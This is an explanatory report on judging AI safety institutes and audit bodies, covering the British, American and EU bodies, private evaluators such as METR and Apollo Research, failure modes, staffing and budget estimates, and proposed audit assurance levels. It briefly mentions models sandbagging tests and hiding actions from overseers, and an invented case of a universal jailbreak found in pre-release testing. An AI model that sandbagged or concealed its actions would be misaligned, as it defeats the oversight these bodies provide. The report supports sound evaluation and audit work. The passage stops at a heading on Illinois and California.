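# How to Judge AI Safety Institutes and AI Auditors Before Something Goes Wrong

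## What are AI safety institutes and AI audit bodies, and what would count as failure?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. An AI audit body is an organisation, independent of AI developers, that checks a developer's safety claims and practices and reports a conclusion that others, such as regulators, insurers or customers, rely on. Britain set up the first institute in November 2023, and most of the private organisations that examine frontier models (models among the most capable of their time) are about the same age. Several institutes have since replaced "safety" in their names with "security" or "standards", but "AI safety institute" remains the common term.

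AI safety institutes and AI audit bodies are hard to judge because they exist to catch dangers before anyone comes to harm. A year without a disaster could mean that an institute did its job well, or that it did nothing and the models happened to be harmless. Telling the two apart early requires knowing what each body can do and what its failure would look like.

### The government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the oldest. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of the government, not an independent regulator. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. Its director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had tested more than 30 models in its first two years.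 The tests cover cyberattack, chemistry and biology, early signs of self-replication, and "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability during a test. AISI also gives away its testing software, which other institutes and private evaluators use.

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access came back after 17 days. That figure is uncertain, because it equals the gap between the two newspaper reports they draw on, and ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test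 latest AI models, minister says*. One gap in access is better documented. AISI wrote in a letter that the American developer Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The British government is considering new law, but none of the changes that the Cabinet Office set out in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) would give AISI a right to a model. They concern the protection of essential services and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

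The American centre has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which NIST describes as the industry's main point of contact within the US government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and assesses foreign models for hidden flaws and influence. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security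 testing* records the centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release.

CAISI cannot demand a model or stop a release either, and other parts of the US government make the more important decisions. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out reading this as a licensing requirement, and it does not mention CAISI by name. Officials finalised the framework in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing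 AI models remains hidden*. Two months later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, and called it a licensing system in practice, though not in name.

The US government can compel AI companies to restrict access to their models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees and lasted about three weeks, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. But the government used export controls, which CAISI has no authority to impose.

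Unlike the other bodies, the European AI Office has legal powers over developers. Part of the European Commission, it supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or if a risk might affect the Union as a whole. Under Article 93 the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers have applied only since August 2026, so there is little record to judge them by. The Act also makes developers responsible for routine testing, so the Office mostly checks their work rather than running tests itself.

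The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Its name is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which reflects a change in its work. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members concentrate on how to test well. They agree, for instance, that evaluators should decide the purpose of a test before running it and should report their uncertainty. They have not agreed on what evaluators should test first when money and staff are short. The network shares methods but has no authority over developers or its own members.

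### Private evaluators and auditors

Private organisations do much of the outside testing. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) can complete, and has reviewed developers' own risk reports. Apollo Research, in London, looks for deceptive behaviour, such as a model hiding what it is doing from the people who oversee it. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well models can attack computer systems and withstand attacks themselves.

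Most of this is evaluation, which tests what a model can or will do. An audit checks more broadly whether the developer's claims about its models, safeguards and internal controls are true. A model might pass every test even if its developer stores it carelessly or ignores its own release rules, and only an audit would find those problems. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI promotes these broader audits but does not perform them, so one would judge it by whether good audits become common, not by how many faults it has found.

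Private evaluators have the same weakness as AISI and CAISI, perhaps to a greater degree. Developers can limit their access or do without them, as the Associated Press (2026) noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*. Laws that require audits are beginning to change this, but so far only for some developers and some kinds of check.

### From access request to release decision

An institute's work forms a chain of inputs, process, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are the staff, money, computing power and legal powers it has. Process is how it works. Outputs are what it produces, chiefly findings and reports, and outcomes are what changes in the world because of them.

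Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 30 days, and an institute asks for access. The institute's inputs are a voluntary agreement, a handful of specialists in biology and computer security, and enough computing power to run long tests. On day 5 the developer provides two versions of the model, the one the public will use and one with reduced safeguards (CAISI's agreements of May 2026 provide for this). In the process that follows, the testers write down what they want to establish, try to draw out the model's best performance, read the transcripts to check that the tests worked, and attack the safeguards. On day 15 they find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to answer almost any dangerous question. The output is their report, which they deliver on day 18.

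So far nothing about the model has changed. The first outcome comes when the developer postpones the release, builds a new filter and sends the model back. The testers confirm that the jailbreak no longer works, and the developer releases the model on day 44. Nobody can observe the outcome that everyone ultimately cares about, an attack that does not take place.

Public claims about institutes often stop partway along this chain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI highly effective, citing the vulnerabilities it has identified, the wide use of its software and the talent it has drawn into government. The vulnerabilities are an output, the talent is an input, and the use of the software is closest to an outcome, although the change is in how other people test. Beaumont writes that AISI helped to fix critical vulnerabilities after work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of them. That is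 an outcome, though it is reported by the institute's own director, and the claim would be stronger with a count of how many the companies fixed.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how the government restricted the model, the company updated its safeguards, and the model came back. These events are consistent with the full chain, but they don't establish that a test by CAISI started them. Crediting an institute with a changed release decision requires evidence for each link, because a government's actions may have little to do with an institute's tests.

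A leading indicator changes before the failure it is meant to warn of. In the invented case, one candidate is the number of days between access and planned release, which was 25. If that number falls to 15 for the next model and 4 for the one after, anyone can see the problem before a dangerous model is released. The number of serious flaws that outsiders discover after release is a lagging indicator, because it changes only after the institute has missed something.

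A measure that moves early must also forecast what happens later. Predictive validity is how well a score taken now forecasts performance measured later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an institute has tested 20 models. It had three weeks or more with 10 of them, and outsiders later found a serious flaw it had missed in 2 of those. It had less than a week with the other 10, and outsiders found a missed flaw in 7. Without knowing the access time, we would put the chance of a miss at 9 in 20, or 45%. Knowing it changes the forecast to 20% or 70%, so access time is a useful indicator. If the counts had been 4 and 5, access time would still have been available early, but it would have changed the forecast only slightly, to 40% or 50%.

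No institute has a long run of comparable cases, so a real table of this sort would be small and noisy. People also act on warnings. If a minister sees the access time fall and secures three more weeks, that may prevent the predicted miss and make the indicator look wrong.

### Five ways to fail

The simplest failure is that the body misses a danger. It may lack the skill to draw out what the model can do, the model may sandbag (deliberately underperform), or the body may test the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the final booking is correct, and a tester who does not read all the steps will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

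A body may also find the danger too late, either because it got access only after release or because its tests were slow. Delay is worst for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's parameters so that anyone can download and run them. No one can recall such a model once copies have spread. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. An assessment after release can still warn users and inform policy, but it cannot affect the release itself.

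A body can also find a danger in time, only for the developer or the government to ignore it. The testers have then done their work, but their output does not change the outcome. Bodies without legal powers are most exposed to this failure. When Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies in October 2026 not to release systems whose risks they could not control, he was making an appeal, because AISI had no power to order them to comply.

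False alarms are also failures, though they are easy to overlook. An institute that declared every model dangerous would never miss a danger, but it would be useless. Judging such a body therefore requires both the share of dangerous models it flags and the share of harmless ones it flags. The June restrictions show how disruptive a mistake could be, because foreign users lost access to two models for about three weeks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, traces the restrictions partly to a disagreement over a perceived jailbreak. The public evidence doesn't show whether the flaw was grave enough to justify the alarm or so minor that this was a damaging false alarm.

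Last, the body may do harm or lose its independence. Testers handle models without safeguards and write down methods of attack, either of which could leak. Security incidents can also happen during testing, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions some in 2026 that involved OpenAI and Anthropic models. Loss of independence is slower and harder to see. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader at the time and, the AP wrote, had stopped publishing its research. NIST has, however, issued a guide to incident readiness under the centre's new name, though such guidance doesn't replace reports on how particular models performed, which Congress had asked about.

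### The dispute over purpose

Whether the White House arrangement is a failure depends on what one thinks CAISSI is for. Some people told the Associated Press that a closer tie to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics think the arrangement could allow officials to alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry.

One view is that institutes serve national security. Executive Order 14409 is based on this view. It includes a classified threshold and gives the National Security Agency a role. Britain moved in the same direction when it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name. NIST wants CAISSI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. On this view, secrecy is often a virtue because adversaries can learn what to aim for from a published test.

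A second view puts standards and innovation first. When Lutnick renamed the American centre, he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and said the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. By March 2026, NIST's list of focus areas for CAISI began with the spread and adoption of AI through the US economy (NIST, 2026). CAISI must now also guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly want Britain's AISI to help domestic testing firms become trusted suppliers, though they concede this would need a political decision to widen its mandate. A body with such a job has a reason to want the industry to do well, which can conflict with reporting that one of the industry's products is unsafe.

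A third group sees public accountability as the purpose. The Associated Press draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should publicly explain such important decisions. RUSI similarly complains that the question of who may use frontier models is quietly moving out of open politics.

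The same five failures look different under each purpose, as the table sets out.

| Failure | National security | Standards and innovation | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger missed | The model can help with cyberattacks or weapons and no one notices | A faulty test method becomes the industry's norm | Harm to consumers, privacy or civil rights goes unnoticed |
| Found too late | An adversary already has the model | Firms have already built products on it | The public is already exposed |
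| Found but ignored | Agencies leave their own systems undefended | Developers do not adopt the recommended practice | The developer releases the model and the public never hears of the warning |
| False alarm | Defenders and allies lose a useful tool | A sound product reaches the market late | People stop believing later warnings |
| Harm or lost independence | Secrets or methods of attack leak | The body favours the firms it works with | Officials soften findings for political reasons |

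The lists overlap. Everyone would count it as a failure if an institute passed as safe a model that can break into hospital systems. In other cases, such as the unpublished American testing framework, the judgment depends on which purpose matters most to the person judging. Someone who cares mainly about security may see keeping the framework unpublished as sensible caution. But a company cannot build to a standard it has not read, and a citizen cannot check whether the government applied the framework at all. An assessor who scores CAISI has to choose among these purposes first and should say which one they chose, since NIST's list of the centre's tasks includes both testing American models and defending American developers against foreign rules.

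## How can the capacity of a national institute be specified?

Once a government has decided what its AI safety institute is for, it needs a capacity specification, which lists the tasks the institute must be able to do, how fast and how well it must do them, and the resources they take. Governments usually publish only a budget or a headcount, neither of which is enough to judge whether an institute falls short. If a minister announces that an institute has 100 staff, nobody can tell whether 100 is too few without knowing how many models they must test, and by when.

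A headcount also leaves out what the staff are good at. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the American centre (CAISI until its latest renaming) as small but reputed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

### From a mandate to a list of resources

A specification starts from the institute's mandate, the job that the law or ministers have given it. CAISI's mandate comes largely from the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025. IFP, a Washington think tank, drew four groups of tasks from that plan and the Commerce Secretary's announcement about CAISI: bringing AI experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring the field and running the tests, and sharing the findings with industry and other countries.

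A task like "monitor the field" is still too vague to staff, because it could mean one analyst who reads papers or fifty people who run tests. A usable task is more specific, such as "test every new model from the five largest developers for help with biological weapons, before release".

Each task then needs a deadline, which usually depends on when developers plan to release their models. The American executive order's 30-day window is one example. Britain's AISI has worked faster, releasing its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An institute that needed two months for the same work would be too late in both cases, even if its report were good.

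Quality is harder to specify. An institute could claim to have tested a model for cyber risk after running one automated test overnight. But models often do better with the right scaffolding (the tools and instructions that testers build around them), so IFP argues that testers must experiment to find the most a model can do. They must also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, tried every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty. A specification could therefore state how many setups testers must try, how much of the output they must read, and what share of deliberately planted faults they must find.

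Listing resources makes sense only after that. Besides staff, an institute needs computing power, access to models, security clearances and secure premises, and some of these take much longer to get than others.

For many tests, an institute can send questions to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Other tests require the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the institute has to host the model itself. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a much larger CAISI, cites an estimate that such work needs only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. The difficulty is keeping the weights secure, because anyone who stole them would have the model. The memo calls for a core facility with no connection to outside networks that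 could withstand attacks by hostile states. It says no existing data centre is secure enough. Its timetable has construction starting only after a year or more, so an institute that waits until a dangerous model arrives to plan such a facility will not have one in time.

"Access to models" needs detail too. AISI's website mentions privileged access to companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reports that its researchers are not told how leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain some of their methods and keep the rest secret. A specification would remove the ambiguity by stating whether testers need the public version of a model, a version with fewer safeguards, its weights, or details of its training.

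Clearances matter because some tests use classified material, for instance on nuclear weapons. A new employee who lacks clearance adds to the headcount but can't work on these tests. IFP expects CAISI to develop many of them with the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security, which have the expertise. CAISI would then need fewer staff of its own, but only if those departments release their people when CAISI needs them.

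### A worked example of staffing

The numbers in this example are invented. Developers release twelve frontier models a year, and an institute tests each one in five risk areas, such as biology and cyberattack. Each area takes 300 person-hours per model, so the year's testing takes 12 × 5 × 300 = 18,000 hours. If each tester has 1,400 hours a year for this work, the institute seems to need about 13 testers.

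That would be enough if the releases came at even intervals. But suppose three developers plan releases in the same two weeks, and the institute must report on all three models before they come out. The testing would take 3 × 5 × 300 = 4,500 hours. One person can work about 70 hours in ten working days, so the institute would need about 64 people. Its 13 testers could finish only a fifth of the work. The institute's required capacity therefore depends on its peak load, because with only enough staff for the average load it couldn't finish its tests on time when several releases coincide.

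The number of staff needed also depends on how early developers provide their models. With four weeks instead of two, 32 people could do the same work. In this example, the extra two weeks add as much capacity as doubling the staff and cost the government far less, although developers may not want to wait.

The figure of 64 is right only if every tester can do every test, which isn't realistic. Each risk area needs 900 of the 4,500 hours, or about 13 people. An institute with 64 testers but only 8 biologists would finish its biology tests six working days late. A specification should therefore count specialists separately.

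Testing new releases takes up only a fifth of the 64 staff's time, so a finance ministry would reasonably ask what they do for the rest of the year. Part of their work is replacing tests that have become too easy for new models. Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer shows which models are more dangerous. Say the institute has 20 sets of tests, and each set takes 1,000 hours to build. If a set lasts five years, replacing them takes 4,000 hours a year, the work of about 3 people. If a set lasts only one year, replacing them takes 20,000 hours a year and about 14 people, more than testing new releases takes on average.

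Staff can do much of this between releases. But if a test proves too easy for a new model during the busy fortnight, someone has to write a harder one immediately, and the peak rises above 64.

The assumption about how long tests last is therefore important. IFP expects that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would free the engineers who wrote them for other work. This seems optimistic, at least for cyberattack tests. The New York Times reports that AISI recently found Anthropic and OpenAI models much quicker at a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human 20 hours. Once models can reliably finish all 32 steps, AISI will need a harder test.

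The institute doesn't have to employ all 64 people permanently. It could borrow staff, hire contractors, automate some of the tests, or decide in advance to test some models less thoroughly. If a minister paid for only 30 testers, they would have 2,100 hours in the busy fortnight, a little less than half of what the work takes. Knowing the shortfall, the minister could choose which models or risks to leave out.

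### The British and American budgets

The AI Security Institute reports on its website that it has funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in total, which is probably a little low because the website also lists policy, operations and strategy teams.

The larger sums in press reports cover several years. The New York Times reports that the government has backed AISI with £360 million, and Mint reports that AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last between three and four years.

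In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million. This doesn't explain why The New York Times's total of £360 million is higher than the £240 million, because the newspaper published its total in May, five months before the announcement. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) didn't give a period for the new money, though it did for another institute in the same package. The money would raise AISI's annual budget to about £106 million if spread over three years, or to £186 million for a single year if AISI spent it all in that year. The money was still in the plans after the Budget, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, an industry association that had asked for more AISI funding.

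The American centre is much smaller. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports the same amount for each of the two previous years.

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer writes that AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. Most of the difference between these comparisons comes from a $10 million loan that CAISI is receiving over two years from a federal technology fund, which brings its total this year to about $15 million. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, or almost six times that total. Transformer adds that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff,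 which suggests that CAISI employs a few dozen people.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient". According to Roll Call, he offered an amendment at a committee meeting in June 2026 to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer's sources say instead that a House rule blocked attempts to add money before anyone could formally introduce them. The bill left the committee with the sum still at $20 million.

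In July, Obernolte still thought the right figure would be "closer to $100 million a year". An earlier draft law he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, though Obernolte hoped for a vote in December.

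### Did anyone work the sums out from tasks?

There is little sign that anyone based most of these figures on an estimate of the work required. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 is the most that the House Committee on Appropriations would allow in such a bill, according to Transformer. Obernolte's $100 million reflects his view that a smaller budget wouldn't cover the centre's duties, but he told the committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much it needed. HM Treasury wrote that AISI's £120 million would pay for testing, research and technical standards, but didn't say how many models AISI would test, how quickly, or with how many people.

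The White House came somewhat closer when it requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027. According to IFP, the request consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for purposes such as rapidly testing frontier models and evaluating Chinese ones. But the administration prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which IFP considers a big jump in models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

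IFP started from tasks, estimating the staff needed for each one. It assumed that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. It then added 10% for further overheads, and on top of that 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing. By this estimate, CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic tests for the most serious risks and write baseline standards, and $84 million to carry out everything in the Action Plan. The largest item in the bigger budget is developing tests and standards, at $24.6 million, compared with $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the tests. The $24.6 million is also the figure most likely to be too small if tests go out of date faster than IFP expects.

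The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

These estimates are similar to each other, to AISI's budget and to Obernolte's guess, but they aren't independent. IFP compared the staffing levels in its estimate with those at AISI and other organisations, so if AISI has too few people, that estimate may be too low as well.

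The estimates also cover different things. IFP's figure leaves less than $6 million a year for computing, and its published costs include no new building. The memo calls for a facility that could hold the weights of the most dangerous models. Which estimate is better depends on whether the centre's tasks require it to hold those weights, which can't be determined from either total.

Neither estimate specifies how many models the centre must be able to test at once or how many days each test may take, although IFP wants continuous monitoring and the memo calls for rapid assessments in an emergency. As the invented example showed, the same yearly workload can require 13 people or 64. The $84 million figure is much better founded than the $20 million one, but Congress can't use it to judge whether CAISI would cope with a busy fortnight.

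### Pay, turnover and dependence on developers

Funding a post doesn't guarantee that anyone qualified will take it. The New York Times reports that AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and that many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. IFP assumes nearly the same salary for CAISI's technical staff and says that senior researchers would need more. H.R. 9363 also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte tried to remove the cap, but he acknowledged that he didn't know the right number either and withdrew that amendment too.

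Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, wants the centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", after which they would presumably return to industry. Short stays make people easier to recruit, but many leave each year. If the 64 testers in the invented example stay for two years each, the institute must replace 32 a year. If each newcomer spends three months on clearance and training before starting to test, the institute needs about 73 posts to keep 64 testers at work.

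Turnover at the top can also be a problem, and a larger budget would not have prevented the departure of two CAISI heads. In April 2026 the White House removed the new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press.

A specification should also record who could take each resource away. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so no developer can cut off its computing power. But developers can withhold their models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

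Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body from AISI, will depend on developers more than AISI does. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits can't pay salaries, and their value depends on what the companies charge. The arrangement may be acceptable for a lab that detects biological threats, but it would be more worrying at AISI, which would then rely on gifts from the companies whose products it judges.

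The same concern applies, less strongly, to IFP's suggestion that industry and charities could support fellowships and partnerships at CAISI through a foundation. IFP would keep public funding for the centre's core work. One way to check for dependence is to identify which tests in the specification would stop if a particular company withdrew its help.

### Two legal models

Aviation already has a rule about working out how many staff a regulator needs. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets it out in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, and reproduces the text in its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Countries must give their aviation authorities enough qualified staff and money. ICAO also recommends that they use a method to determine how many safety staff they need, based on the size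 and complexity of their aviation industry. A separate annex requires countries to use such a method to set the number of inspectors who oversee aircraft operators. Each country can choose its own method, but having one lets it explain why it employs 40 inspectors rather than 20.

The rule has not solved the problem. ICAO found that 45% of countries do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because industry pays more. About 35% lack an effective way to ensure that their safety authorities have enough money. ICAO says the main obstacle to effective oversight is the lack of a mechanism for ensuring sufficient staff. Annex 19 recommends that countries use pay and working conditions to recruit and retain qualified people, but a recommendation can't make a finance ministry provide the money. An AI institute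 has the same trouble competing with industry, so a staffing method would show how many more people it needs but wouldn't fill the posts.

Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to give the national authorities that enforce the Act adequate money, staff and technical resources. These authorities must have enough permanently available people with expertise in areas such as AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and member states must reassess these needs every year. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also required member states to report their authorities' money and staff, and whether these are adequate, to the European Commission by 2 August 2025 and every two years after that. The Commission passes the information to the European AI Board, where member states can discuss it and make recommendations.

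The Article 70 duty is useful because it requires governments to assess their own authorities' resources at regular intervals. But the article doesn't define "adequate" or say how to measure it, and it doesn't require governments to publish their reports. It also covers only national authorities, which excludes the European AI Office because it is part of the Commission.

The two approaches would work better together. A government could use a staffing method like the one ICAO recommends and then report the result under Article 70. If it reported that an authority needs 13 cybersecurity specialists at its busiest and has 8, the Board could discuss a specific shortfall instead of receiving a statement that resources are adequate, which it couldn't check.

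## What does an independent AI auditor need before its opinion is worth relying on?

An insurer or a hospital that relies on a private audit of an AI developer usually sees only the auditor's conclusion. This makes its job harder than that of a finance ministry, which can judge a government institute by asking whether its staff can finish their work on time. A conclusion of "no serious problems found" could follow from six months of skilled work or from an afternoon with documents the developer chose. To tell which, the reader needs to know whether the auditor is competent and independent, what access it had to the developer, and whether another auditor could repeat its method.

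### Four requirements and how to check them

Being competent to test for one risk doesn't make an auditor competent to test for another, and the same is true of an institute's testers. A reasonable check is whether the auditor names, for every risk the audit covers, someone who has tested a frontier model for that risk, and publishes the share of deliberately planted faults its team found in a trial. Few organisations could pass this check for every risk on their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a lead auditor hire specialists as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit.

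That paper is the most detailed proposal for AI audits so far. Its lead author founded AVERI, which promotes such audits, and its co-authors come from more than two dozen organisations, including some that would carry them out. They have an interest in there being more audits, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

One way to check an auditor's independence is to ask it to publish the share of its income that comes from the developer, and to set a maximum in advance. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for staff who move in either direction between developers and auditors, and new ways of paying auditors, since other industries have had trouble when the audited company pays. A low maximum would be hard to meet in such a small market. An auditor whose only income comes from auditing eight developers gets at least an eighth of it from its largest client, and with only two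 clients the share rises to at least half.

The auditor can document its access by keeping a log of everything it asked for, with the date it received each item or the developer's reason for refusing. Brundage and colleagues argue that an unjustified refusal should count against the developer, as it can in financial auditing. The auditor must also confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use, because a developer might switch on a new tool or loosen a filter after the test, and the result would then no longer describe the current system.

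A method is repeatable if a second team, working from the first team's records, reaches the same conclusion. The records must therefore include the exact version of the model, its settings, the questions and the scoring rules. An overseer could check whether a method is repeatable by asking another team to redo a small part of each audit. The records should be shared with other auditors but not published, because a developer could train its next model to pass a published test. Agreement between teams is limited evidence that a conclusion is correct, since both may make the same mistake.

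### The four AI Assurance Levels

How thorough an audit must be depends on how people will use its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a little internal information | Most of what the developer tells it | A few weeks of testing turned up no evidence of a particular danger |
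| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test records, records of decisions, and interviews with staff | The samples are typical and the developer is not trying to deceive | The developer's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules this time |
| AAL-3, high | Every model in full, the training data, and major safety decisions as staff make them, over several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The developer has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
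| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records from all the computing infrastructure, and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Well-studied encryption holds and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | The developer kept to an agreement, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

A developer might sell a well-guarded chatbot while its own engineers use a stronger model without safeguards. An AAL-1 audit of the chatbot could be accurate and still miss the second model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for mistaking a true finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole. At AAL-2, auditors might learn of the stronger model from interviews or records of computing use, unless it fell outside their samples or the developer hid it. At AAL-3, they would account for the developer's computing power and notice a large training run that nobody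 had mentioned. If the developer had skilfully falsified those accounts, discovering it would probably take an AAL-4 audit.

AAL-1 roughly matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though they describe these estimates as very uncertain.

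In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, partly for technical reasons. AAL-3 requires compute accounting, which means tracking a developer's use of computing power closely enough to reveal hidden training runs. Nobody does this well yet. Auditors also need complete access to the models without making them easier to steal. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has tested a method with Anthropic and Britain's AISI that uses secure chips to protect both the model and the test, but only on small systems outside commercial use. AAL-4 would add checks on the hardware, including taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

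The other difficulty is organisational. At AAL-3, a developer would have to admit auditors for years and let them examine anything, and someone other than the developer would have to pay. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. That is a big condition, so a legislator writing audit rules for 2028 could not count on either level being ready.

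Even a sound audit conclusion goes out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions under which it stays valid, and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would review a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine new releases as they come out, and monitor the live system automatically.

### An auditor of auditors

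An insurer can read an auditor's log of refusals, but it can't redo the audit. Brundage and colleagues would have audits checked by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would have final approval of the new body's standards, which would give it legitimacy, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for bad work. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audits themselves.

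They propose that private organisations carry out the audits under public supervision, because they distrust both fully governmental and fully private auditing. Governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with the technology, and a government that did all the auditing would hold a great deal of power over the industry. A wholly private system could turn into box-ticking, with nobody to punish a careless auditor. Under the proposal, the public supervisor would still have to compete for the same specialists.

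### What Illinois and California now require

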